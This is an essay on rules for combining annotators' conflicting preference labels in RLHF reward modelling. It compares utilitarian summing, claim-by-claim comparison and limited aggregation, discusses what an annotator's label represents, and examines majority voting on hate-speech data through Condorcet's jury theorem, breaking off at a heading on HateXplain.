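# Weighing individual claims versus summing preferences when pooling annotator judgments

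## Summing preferences and weighing claims

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human opinion. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers show people, called annotators, pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which response is better, and train the model to produce more of the kind the annotators picked. Annotators often disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, and some arises because annotators want different things from a chatbot or because a response that mildly pleases one of them would do real harm to another. The developers still need a single training target, so they need a rule for combining the conflicting judgments.

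Moral philosophers have a long-running dispute about a problem of much the same shape. When helping some people means failing to help others, one can add up what everyone stands to gain and go with the larger total. Or one can compare individuals one by one and side with the person who has the most at stake, however many others stand on the far side. The methods come apart where a few people care a great deal and many people care a little. Pools of annotators can contain exactly that mixture, which is why it matters whether the philosophers' distinction carries over to them. (It may not: an annotator's click is not obviously a claim on anyone.)

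### How judgments become a trained model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. It begins with an annotator reading a prompt and two candidate responses and marking the better one. When annotators rank several responses at once, developers often break the ranking into pairs.

The developers then use the comparisons to train a separate model, called the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training adjusts it until the responses annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Annotators can judge only a tiny sample, so the reward model has to extend their judgments to new prompts and responses, and to a wider population of users who never labelled anything.

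The chatbot is then trained further. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards higher scores, less a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. When the penalty is small, even a narrow gap in reward can almost eliminate the lower-scoring response. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained model's odds of giving one response rather than another are its original odds multiplied by *e* to the power of β times the gap in reward, where β rises as the penalty falls. If the model was originally equally likely to give either of two responses, and the reward model scores them half a point apart, the trained model gives the higher-scoring one about 73 per cent of the time when β is 2 and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 10.

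When annotators want the same thing and only make occasional mistakes, pooling many judgments cancels out the errors. But the reward model gives each response only one score, and if annotators want different things, no score fits them all. Fitting the model then determines how much each annotator's judgment counts. As Halpern and colleagues observe, this makes reward modelling a way of combining preferences as well as a form of statistical estimation, whether or not developers think of it that way. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, which discards information about how the annotators split. Others use every comparison in Bradley–Terry pooling, the standard method, which fits one score per response as if all annotators shared one scale. No option is neutral, because every method applies some rule for combining preferences.

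Most of the field leans towards combining preferences and maximising the result. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list this among four standing assumptions of alignment practice. They suggest drawing instead on egalitarian theories, prioritarian theories (which give extra weight to the badly off), or contractualist theories (which look for principles that each person could accept). Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, tentatively attributes part of this tendency to the training method. Reinforcement learning, which the chatbot undergoes in its last stage of training, maximises reward over time, and utilitarianism has the same structure. Rights are harder to fit in because they are claims that individuals hold against collectives, and they are hard to add up. This explanation covers only what training does with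 a reward once there is one. A developer could build the reward by comparing individual claims and then maximise it with the same algorithm, so the training method does not by itself determine how to combine many people's judgments into one number.

### Adding everything up

Full aggregation is the view that one should always choose the option with the greatest sum of satisfied claims or welfare, however small each part of the sum. A claim here is a person's moral reason for being favoured in a choice. It is stronger when the person is worse off or has a larger stake. A person's stake is how much better or worse off they would be under one option than under the other. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of full aggregation, though it gives no extra weight to the badly off.

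Summing preferences is easy to confuse with majority rule. Nagel's *The Justification of Equality*, the text of a 1977 lecture, describes utilitarianism as a kind of majority rule that counts interests weighted by their intensity rather than persons. A few people with a lot at stake can therefore outweigh many with little at stake. This distinction matters below because some of the problems people blame on summing come from counting people without weighing their interests.

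According to *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that individual utilities should be summed. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for summing them in 1955. His first premise is that the rankings of prospects by how good they are for each person, and the ranking by how good they are overall, all obey expected utility theory. This is the standard account of choice under risk, on which a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. His second premise, ex-ante Pareto, is that a prospect at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. Together, these premises imply that one prospect is better than another exactly when it has the higher sum of individual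 utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove a small case with fruit. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. For each of them, a banana is the best possible outcome and a coconut the worst, so a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is the number *a* such that an apple is as good for her as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, *s*, is defined in the same way. Overall value has a separate scale, from 0 when both receive coconuts to 1 when both receive bananas. The unknown is *x*, the overall value of Ann getting an apple and Bob a strawberry.

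Now toss a coin, and compare two ways of using it:

- On heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry; on tails both get coconuts. This gamble is worth half of *x*.
- On heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut; on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both gambles, Ann has an equal chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an equal chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The gambles are therefore equally good for each of them, and by ex-ante Pareto equally good overall. If *w* is the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and *v* is the value of the reverse, then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is worth *aw*, and a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth *sv*. The second gamble is worth half the sum of these values, so *x* = *aw* + *sv*. The overall value of the outcome is thus a weighted sum of its values to Ann and Bob.

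This is a strong conclusion from modest premises, and anyone who rejects full aggregation has to say which premise is false. The obvious candidate is ex-ante Pareto, as used in the coin step. In the first gamble Ann and Bob either both do well or both do badly, while in the second one of them is certain to get a coconut and the other to do well. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will not accept that the gambles are equally good merely because each person's chances are the same in both. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, counts this as a principled reason to reject the premise.

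Other critics accept the premises but dispute what the theorem shows. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities are numbers derived from rankings of gambles, and that their sum need not be a sum of well-being. Greaves replies that utilitarians before decision theory did not use "well-being" for one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise in his own way. Even if she is right, the theorem guarantees only that weights such as *w* and *v* exist. It does not determine how many of Ann's units equal one of Bob's. This matters a good deal for annotators, because anyone who wants to add up stakes across people has to get the exchange rate from somewhere else.

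The hardest case for full aggregation is a familiar one, which Voorhoeve (2015) presents in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*. A public health system with a fixed budget can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or spare some number of people a mild headache lasting a day. If all claims are summed, the system should let the young adult die once the number of headaches is large enough. Giving extra weight to the badly off only raises the number required.

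Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, considers two ways to keep adding harms without concluding that enough headaches outweigh a death. Both look worse than the problem. The first treats death as infinitely bad. Then no number of people facing a slightly lesser harm could outweigh one death, and two deaths are no worse than one. The second assumes that the total badness of headaches approaches a ceiling below the badness of a death. If serious harms have ceilings too, then once enough people face a severe disability, one more adds little to the total, and it becomes better to save *n* people from the disability and one person from a headache than to save *n* + 1 from the disability.

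### Comparing claims one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a case that is closer to serving a large public. Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, someone must switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Under full aggregation, fifteen minutes of annoyance for each of enough viewers would outweigh one man's hour of agony, so he would be left there until the match ended. Scanlon thinks it right to rescue him at once. Bertram (2006), in the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage and half-jokingly doubts that most people share this conviction. His doubt is still a good reason not to rest a theory on the case alone.

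Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a supply of a drug that can save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers who need a fifth each. Most people think one should save the five because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek's David asks, "Worse for whom?" For each of the six, their own death is worse. Nobody undergoes all five deaths, so there is nobody for whom they are five times as bad as one. The same holds for lesser harms, since many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. If none of the sufferers could individually give David a reason to accept the greater loss, then in Taurek's view they cannot give him one as a group.

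Taurek would toss a coin between the one and the five, and even between one and fifty. He does not say, however, that the greater pain must take priority when pains differ. He objects to summing but leaves open what should replace it.

Nagel proposes looking at each alternative from every affected person's point of view, finding the person to whom it is most unacceptable, and choosing the alternative for which that objection is mildest. He applies this to a family with two children, one healthy and happy and the other suffering from a painful handicap. Moving to the city would get the second child treatment, which would make that child less miserable though not happy. Moving to the suburbs would benefit the first child more than the city would benefit the second. Nagel still thinks it is more urgent to help the second child. He thinks a third child, as healthy and happy as the first, would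 not change that urgency. The method compares people in pairs, so adding people to one side does not change the comparison.

Under claim-by-claim comparison, one should satisfy the strongest individual claim, however many weaker claims oppose it. The best reason for it is that the decision can be justified to each person who loses. We can tell a football fan who misses fifteen minutes of the match that Jones would have lost far more. If the match stays on, nobody in the audience can say the same to Jones. The audience's losses outweigh his pain only when added together, and no single person with a claim against Jones bears that total.

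On this view, as Voorhoeve points out, the strength of a claim depends both on how much its holder would gain and on how badly off the holder would otherwise be, and neither always takes priority. Someone moderately well off who stands to gain a great deal can have a stronger claim than someone worse off who stands to gain very little. The view therefore differs from maximin, the rule of always favouring the worst-off person, though people often confuse the two.

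The weakest part of Taurek's case is his claim that a third party may do whatever an affected person may do. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, challenges this claim with a case of two strangers, one of whom will die unless the other loses an arm. If the second may keep his arm, Taurek's claim implies that a bystander may save the arm and let the first man die. Taurek accepts this, but the two choosers differ because the bystander's own arm is not at risk. Someone designing a pooling rule is roughly in the bystander's position and cannot appeal to the partiality that annotators may have for themselves.

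Claim-by-claim comparison faces its strongest objection when the many also stand to lose a great deal. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, points out that the view requires saving one person from death over sparing any number of people paraplegia. Nagel himself found it very difficult to believe that the numbers do not count when the choice is between severe hardship for a few and less severe but substantial hardship for many more. He admitted, however, that he had no foundation for a view that let them count only sometimes.

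### Counting only the claims that are close enough

Limited aggregation tries to hold on to both reactions. It allows weaker claims to combine against a stronger one, but only if they are close enough to it in strength. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, collects the main versions. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities excludes some gains and losses from a decision as too small when others have much more at stake. Scanlon, in the same book that contains Jones, says that the number of people on each side matters when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater, and otherwise does not. The most exact statement is a principle that Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, named Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five clauses, which in slightly different words are these:

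1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A person with nothing at stake has none.
2. Claims compete when there is no way to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger (a) the more its holder's well-being would rise with help, and (b) the lower the level from which it would rise.
4. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim that competes with it, and only then.
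5. One should choose the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, counting each in proportion to its strength.

Without the fourth clause, the principle would be full aggregation. If the clause let through only claims as strong as the strongest, the principle would come close to claim-by-claim comparison, with numbers used only to break ties.

Voorhoeve offers a test for whether a claim is "strong enough" to weigh against a stronger one, so that the threshold isn't simply adjusted until the answers look right. The weaker claim is relevant if a person who held it, and who cared about himself as much as morality permits, would be allowed to put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. A man who could use his own resources either to prevent his own paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness may look after himself, since curing the stranger would be admirable but is more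 than duty requires. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death. A headache is not, because he may not prevent his own headache instead of saving the stranger's life.

The argument has some force because it starts from the one-to-one comparisons that opponents of adding already favour. In the headache case, those comparisons all support saving the life. Even the headache sufferers, being as selfish as they are allowed to be, must rank the life first, so there is no conflict to resolve by adding. Steuwer imagines telling them that they would not have been permitted to rescue themselves, so they can hardly complain that a stranger did not. In the paraplegia case, each person may reasonably press his own claim, so there is a conflict, and adding is a way to resolve it.

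Voorhoeve reports a little evidence on how common these views are, from an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. It asked whether some number of paraplegias should take priority over one young adult's life, and whether some number of headaches should. About 64 per cent said yes to paraplegias and no to headaches, which is the pattern of limited aggregation. About 31 per cent said no to both. Only 4 per cent said yes to both, as required by full aggregation, the view closest to how reward modelling normally works. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the topic were probably overrepresented.

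Limited aggregation is weakest when the claims on one side differ greatly in strength. Tomlin shows that the fourth clause then becomes ambiguous and that each reading leads to odd verdicts.

### Three profiles of a hundred people

Suppose a chatbot must give the same response, either A or B, to a hundred people who ask for a week's meal plan. Response A gives calorie figures for every dish, and response B leaves them out. Most of the people find the figures slightly useful, but a few have a history of eating disorders, and the figures could seriously harm them.

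We assume for now that everyone's stake can be measured on a common scale, which Harsanyi's theorem does not provide. We also assume that the hundred people start out equally well off, so the strength of a claim is just the size of the stake. For limited aggregation, we count a claim as relevant if it is at least one fifth as strong as the strongest claim competing with it.

| | Favouring A | Favouring B | Majority vote | Full aggregation | Claim-by-claim comparison | Limited aggregation |
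|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | 80 people gain 1 each (total 80) | 20 people gain 10 each (total 200) | A | B | B | B |
| Profile 2 | 98 people gain 1 each (total 98) | 2 people gain 10 each (total 20) | A | A | B | B |
| Profile 3 | 98 people gain 4 each (total 392) | 2 people gain 10 each (total 20) | A | A | B | A |

Majority vote picks A every time because it depends only on which side has more people. Claim-by-claim comparison picks B every time because the largest single stake is always a 10 on B's side. Full aggregation switches from B to A between the first two profiles, as the minority shrinks from twenty people to two and its total falls from 200 to 20. Limited aggregation switches from B to A between the last two. In Profile 2, each of the 98 has a claim one tenth as strong as the strongest, which is below the threshold, so none of their claims count and B wins. In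 Profile 3, each of the 98 has a claim two fifths as strong, which is enough to count, so A wins by 392 to 20.

The threshold of one fifth is a stipulation, since Voorhoeve's test concerns what a person may permissibly prefer and does not yield a fraction. Any threshold above one tenth and no higher than two fifths gives the same three verdicts in the table.

Full aggregation gives small minorities less protection than Profile 1 might suggest. For 20 people to outweigh 80 who gain 1 each, each of the 20 needs a stake above 4. For 2 people to outweigh 98, each needs a stake above 49. The required stake rises steeply as the group gets smaller, so a group that makes up a fraction of one per cent of users will almost never outweigh the rest, whatever the response does to its members.

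### Unmeasured strength and outnumbered strength

In Profile 1 the majority chose A by 80 votes to 20, but a utilitarian, a follower of Nagel and a follower of Voorhoeve would each have chosen B. All three would say the vote went wrong because it counted only how many people preferred each option, and nobody asked how much was at stake.

No other rule for combining the same votes would help. Suppose that in a different group of 100 people, 80 again gain 1 from A, but the other 20 gain only one half from B. The vote is still 80 to 20, but now all three moral views choose A. Any rule that uses only the votes must give the same answer for both groups, so it must be wrong about one of them on all three views. Votes don't measure the strength of people's preferences, which is a fault whether or not one believes in summing, and only more information can fix it.

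Profile 2 can go wrong in a different way. If the developers measure the stakes perfectly and add them up, they get 98 for A and 20 for B, and choose A. They count the stakes of the two people with 10 each in full, but the many small stakes on the other side add up to more. We can call this outnumbered strength. Someone who believes in full aggregation sees nothing wrong with this, but anyone who holds either of the other views thinks the two people have the better claim and should win. Both sides accept the measurements, so more precise ones would not settle the disagreement, which is about whether claims should simply be summed.

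A developer who looks only at the finished chatbot cannot tell which failure has occurred. In Profile 2, a majority vote picks A without measuring anything, and a careful sum also picks A. A defensible outcome also does not show that the rule was sound. Profiles 2 and 3 produce identical votes, 98 to 2, but limited aggregation gives them opposite answers, so a majority vote that picks A in Profile 3 agrees with limited aggregation only by luck.

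Whether either failure leaves evidence is a separate question from whether the choice was right. A silent override is a result that goes against a strong minority claim when nothing in the pooled labels or the trained reward shows that the claim existed. The clearest example is a majority label of "A is better", which drops the judgments of the 20 people in Profile 1 before the reward model is trained. Keeping the vote count helps only partly, because it doesn't record how strong a claim is. A split of 98 to 2 shows that two people chose B, but they may have had a strong claim, preferred B only slightly, or clicked carelessly.

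An outnumbered claim can also disappear if the developers add up the stakes, keep only the totals and train the reward model on those, since 20 points for B could come from two people with 10 each or twenty people with 1 each. If the record keeps each person's stake, anyone can find the two entries of 10 in the data, and the developers can defend their choice of A or change their minds. A utilitarian has as much reason as anybody to want that record, because nobody can check the sum without it.

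## Whether an annotator's label expresses a claim

In the meal-plan example, we assumed that somebody knew what each of the hundred people stood to gain or lose, but developers usually have only labels. An annotator who marks a reply "harmful" might be applying the company's rules, reporting what she takes to be a fact, casting a vote, or objecting to something that would hurt her. The dispute about summing claims is directly about the last of these, so we need to know which of them the annotators were doing before we apply it to a pool of labels.

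### Three jobs an annotator can have

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rarely say which role they intend, although the choice affects whom they should hire and how they should handle disagreement among annotators.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. The designers should hire people likely to judge as they would, ask questions such as which reply best fits company policy, and check the answers against examples they have labelled themselves. They can treat disagreement as noise, so a single yes or no per reply is usually enough. OpenAI worked roughly this way on InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and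 they counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Under this model, overriding a dissenting annotator does not wrong her, because she was asked only what the designers would say. Users may still have a complaint against the designers if the designers' views are bad.

Under the evidence model, annotators know something that the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. The designers should then look for experts, ask them to judge using what they know, and treat agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. Taking the majority's answer can be reasonable here, by reasoning similar to Condorcet's jury theorem. Annotators may instead be evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. The designers then need a representative sample, or people who are unusually good at judging what the community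 thinks. They should also keep the percentage who said yes, because a 70–30 split is the information they want and not a defect in the data.

Under the evidence model, the main risk of overriding a dissenter is making an error. Coyne adds that excluding a whole group from the judgment can also be unjust, partly because people exposed to a harm can often foresee it when outsiders cannot.

In the authority model, annotators act like a small legislature. Their answers bind the designers because of who the annotators are, whether or not the answers are correct. This is plausible only if the panel is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed, at least implicitly, to defer to it. The natural question to ask annotators is whether the system should be able to produce a given output. Because the panel sets the standard, neither the designers' own labels nor agreement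 between annotators is a test of quality. The method of pooling votes needs a separate moral argument. Majority rule is the usual starting point, and it is easier to defend when the people who lose one vote have a fair chance of winning others. An annotator who loses a fair vote has arguably not been wronged, but if the designers discard her vote because they dislike it, they wrong both her and the public she represents.

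Some combinations of these roles make no sense. Designers who remove annotators for disagreeing with them cannot also claim that the panel speaks for the public. Coyne thinks evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because juries are usually right and because of how jurors are chosen.

The bigger practical problem is that instructions often don't say whose standards annotators should apply. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean harmless by company policy, by the annotator's own standards or by those of her community. Annotators will interpret this differently and so answer different questions. If the developers then discard outliers as noise, they may remove minority views that they should have recorded.

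### When the label reveals a stake

None of these three roles requires the annotator to have a personal stake. An annotator might also call a reply harmful because it would harm her or people like her, a fourth possibility that Coyne's models do not explicitly include.

An annotator who says "this would hurt me" is giving evidence about her own life, so her label is close to the evidence model. But when annotators disagree about a shared question, they cannot all be right, whereas "this would hurt me" and "this would not hurt me" can both be true when different people say them. Averaging those two answers trades one person's interests against another's rather than cancelling out a mistake, and the moral theories apply to that tradeoff.

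To collect labels that express claims, developers would have to recruit people affected by the replies and oversample small groups with a lot at stake. They would ask each annotator what a reply would do to her and how bad that would be. They would check her answer by asking her again or finding out what later happened to her, because other people's answers are weak evidence of what she has at stake. They would then need a moral view about how to combine the results.

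Suppose a hundred annotators see the meal plan with calorie figures and answer the question "Is this reply harmful?" Ninety-four say no and six say yes.

If the annotators' job is extension, the developers should check whether their own policy allows calorie figures. If it does, the six annotators misapplied it. If it doesn't, the other 94 misapplied it, and the developers should side with the six.

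If the developers treat the annotators' labels as evidence about a fact, they are trying to find out whether such replies tend to make eating disorders worse. If the six are the only clinicians in the pool, their answer may deserve more weight than everyone else's. If the developers treat the labels as evidence about a community's views, they record that 6 per cent think the reply harmful, without overriding anyone.

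On the authority reading, a representative panel has voted 94 to 6 to permit the reply, and under majority rule that settles it.

Now suppose the six have a history of eating disorders and said yes because the figures would harm them, while the others find the figures mildly useful. The vote no longer determines the right answer. As in the three profiles, the answer depends on how much each person stands to gain or lose, and on whether their claims should be summed.

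The labels are identical in all these cases, so the developers can't tell which case they are in by analyzing the labels. Asking the six to say whom the reply would harm, and how badly, would help a lot.

### Annotators are seldom the people affected

Companies mostly pay annotators to judge replies meant for somebody else. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the labels typically judge how well a reply meets a standard such as harmlessness, and do not express what the annotator would want as a user. Such judgments can be only loosely connected to anyone's welfare. The researchers imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, which may accurately reflect their immediate enjoyment, but the survey leaves out the copyright holders, who have the strongest objection. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might be given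 a veto.

No pooling rule can protect a claim that is missing from the labels, and the claims of small groups will often be missing. If 2 per cent of users have a history of eating disorders and the developers draw five annotators at random for each reply, about nine panels in ten will contain nobody from that group. All five annotators may then call the meal plan harmless, and the group's claim is overridden without any dissenting label.

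One remedy is to give more weight to the people whom a text targets or affects. But an annotator can also report a stake that other people have and she does not. A nurse on an eating-disorders ward may know better than most patients how calorie figures affect them. Her label is testimony about the patients' claims, so if the developers ignore it, they may be wronging the patients.

It is hard to tell from existing data how often labels carry this kind of information. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people from the online panel Prolific to rate the harmfulness of 150 user requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings. They may have been reacting to a threat to themselves, which would fit the stake reading, and they may also have known more about the effects of such content, which would fit the evidence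 reading. The researchers told participants to use their own values and judgment, so the ratings don't distinguish the two.

An annotator's background is also not a good substitute for asking her. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings on their own, and about 7 per cent when Li and colleagues also allowed for interactions between traits. Most of the variation was between requests, which limits how much any trait could explain. Even so, a developer who had all of an annotator's survey answers would know little about what she had at stake.

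### Labels with no settled preference behind them

A label may also reflect nothing stable. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on a long line of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. They call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, and from measurement artifacts, such as a high score from someone who has not read the reply.

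Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which people scored replies from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases where one annotator had scored the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person rated an ordinary answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a real but unsettled preference. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are in general. In their other dataset, PluriHarms, one annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of nearly the same request.

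Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts in one dataset, PluriHarms. To measure consistency, they used three language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with the variation in random sets of the same size drawn from her own ratings. They split the annotators at the median and counted the less consistent half as inconsistent. To simulate panels, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt, either from everyone or from one half only, and took a majority vote with a cut-off of 50 on the harm scale.

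The 18.6 per cent figure probably overstates the effect it describes. In the appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did, compared with panels drawn from everyone. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped 11.3 per cent of the labels. Adding the 11 prompts that changed when only the inconsistent half voted gives 18.7 per cent, which suggests that the published figure combines the two results. Li and colleagues had also filled the dataset with borderline requests, whose labels flip more easily than most.

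More seriously, this measure does not show whether people change their minds. An annotator who thinks everything to do with weapons is dangerous will give similar ratings throughout that theme and count as consistent. One who distinguishes a question about gun law from a request for an untraceable gun will give very different ratings, and may count as inconsistent for noticing a real difference. The annotators in the consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half makes the pool stricter and may discard some considered, more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

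Whether to filter out unstable answers depends on the annotator's job. Under the extension and evidence models, developers have good reason to discount an unstable answer because it is a poor guide to what they want to know. Discounting it is harder to justify under the authority model, since we don't normally take away people's votes because they waver.

On the stake reading, an unstable label is weak evidence of a claim, but it does not show that there is no claim. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might rate the meal plan 20 one day and 80 the next, depending on how she feels, and the plan could still harm her. Her case is harder to settle if a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers, because we then have to decide which of her preferences counts. Stability proves little either, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will pass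 every consistency test while answering a different question from everyone else.

The cheapest remedy that Ghafouri and colleagues propose is to show each annotator 5 to 8 per cent of her items twice, at least 20 items apart. They also recommend offering an "unsure" option. Both would help identify answers that annotators have little basis for, though neither measures how much anyone has at stake.

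### Agreeing on norms instead of pooling preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that better data would not fix the problem with pooled preferences, because preferences are only information about what people value and so are the wrong thing to aim at. They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate the norms it should follow, with different norms for systems in different roles. They favour a more demanding version of this proposal, in which developers must be able to justify the norms to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. For meal plans, one such norm might be to leave out calorie figures unless the user asks for them. People who want the figures would have to type a few more words, but people whom the figures might harm would no longer see them unless they asked.

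One argument for agreeing on principles instead of summing preferences is that summing requires a common scale for everyone's gains and losses, and people are unlikely ever to agree on one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect it to be much easier to agree on some principles. The public can also debate a principle more easily than the details of how a model was trained, and companies that would never agree to maximise everyone's satisfaction might accept rules that benefit them all. If the parties cannot agree, developers could use norms that people would accept under suitable conditions. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could run its own.

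Someone who believes in full aggregation can accept much of this. A standard for what makes an outcome right need not be the procedure people follow in practice, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out. If labels measure stakes badly, following negotiated norms may well produce more total welfare than adding up labels, and a utilitarian should favour the norms for that reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that one might defend norms by their consequences, but they prefer to base them on fair agreement, which does not require everyone to rank consequences the same way.

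The aggregationist can also defend summing by asking what people would agree to. Apart from his theorem, Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would give everyone's utility equal weight. In Profile 2, such a person would have a 98 per cent chance of gaining 1 from response A and a 2 per cent chance of gaining 10 from response B. The expected gains are 0.98 and 0.2, so she would choose A, as full aggregation does.

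A contractualist like Scanlon would answer that each of the two people with 10 at stake knows that A is bad for her and can object to it on that ground, because she is not gambling on who she will be. But the moral views disagree about whether her objection is reasonable when 98 other people would each lose a little. Negotiating norms does not avoid that question, but it makes the decision public, because people can read a published norm and object to it, which they can hardly do with a reward model's scores.

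Developers who rely on norms still need annotators. Even when everyone agrees that a chatbot should avoid harmful or hateful replies, someone has to decide which replies those are. Developers will ask several people, get different answers, and again need a rule for combining them.

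## Majority-vote labels in hate-speech data

Majority vote is the simplest rule for combining annotators' answers, and developers have long used it to build hate-speech detectors, which flag posts for removal or review. Several annotators read each post and choose a label from a short list. The developers keep the label most of them chose, set the individual answers aside, and train the detector as if that label were a fact about the post.

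If two of five annotators call a post offensive, the majority-vote training label is "not offensive", the same as if nobody had objected. As in the three profiles, the minority is outvoted regardless of how much its members have at stake, whether they found the post slightly rude or belong to a group it urged readers to attack.

Close votes can make up a large part of such data. For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected five judgments on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. The annotators were unanimous on about 43 per cent of the tweets and split 3–2 on about 28 per cent. A random sample would probably contain fewer close votes, because the researchers chose to include many tweets on which automatic classifiers disagreed. They had already removed annotators who did badly on tweets with agreed answers, so carelessness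 is unlikely to explain most of the splits. When they read the 3–2 tweets, they found that many needed missing context. The writer of one tweet, for example, wished that somebody had thrown "this clowns bike" off a bridge, but the tweet didn't show who the clown was. Some of these disputes might disappear if annotators could see the whole conversation, but others come from differences that more context would not remove.

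### Condorcet's defence of the majority

The best argument for majority vote is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the right one. Then the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching 1.

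If annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4 per cent of the time. This is the sum of the probability that all three are right (0.343) and the probability that exactly two are (0.441). With five annotators, the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. For a question such as whether a post contains a particular slur, this is a good reason to go with the majority, because the answers that developers throw away are mostly mistakes.

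The theorem requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, and this condition is the first to fail when people differ in their values. Suppose 70 per cent of possible annotators would leave a post up, and the other 30 per cent want it removed because it threatens them. By the same arithmetic, a random panel of three sides with the larger group 78.4 per cent of the time, and a panel of five 83.7 per cent of the time. If the disagreement doesn't come from a mistake by the smaller group, hiring more annotators only makes that group more likely to be outvoted.

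The theorem could still apply to moral questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a standard that a society has constructed for itself could supply the correct answer, as long as it exists before the vote. A more common problem is ambiguity, as with the word "harmless" in OpenAI's instructions. If annotators interpret the question differently, there is no single correct answer for the majority to find.

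Differences in exposure to harm undermine the assumption that everyone is equally likely to be right. For example, one annotator might belong to the group a post targets and correctly judge coded insults 90 per cent of the time, while two outsiders do so 60 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, a majority of the three is right 79.2 per cent of the time, less often than she is alone. Most annotators may also be wrong more often than right, for instance about an insult that few outsiders know. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time and a majority of five only 31.7 per cent.

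Annotators' judgments are probably not independent either. Annotators read the same guidelines, see the same post without its context, and often come from similar backgrounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such common causes link people's errors even if they never talk to each other. If one annotator misses an insult because of something she shares with the others, they will probably miss it too.

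### Disputed posts in HateXplain

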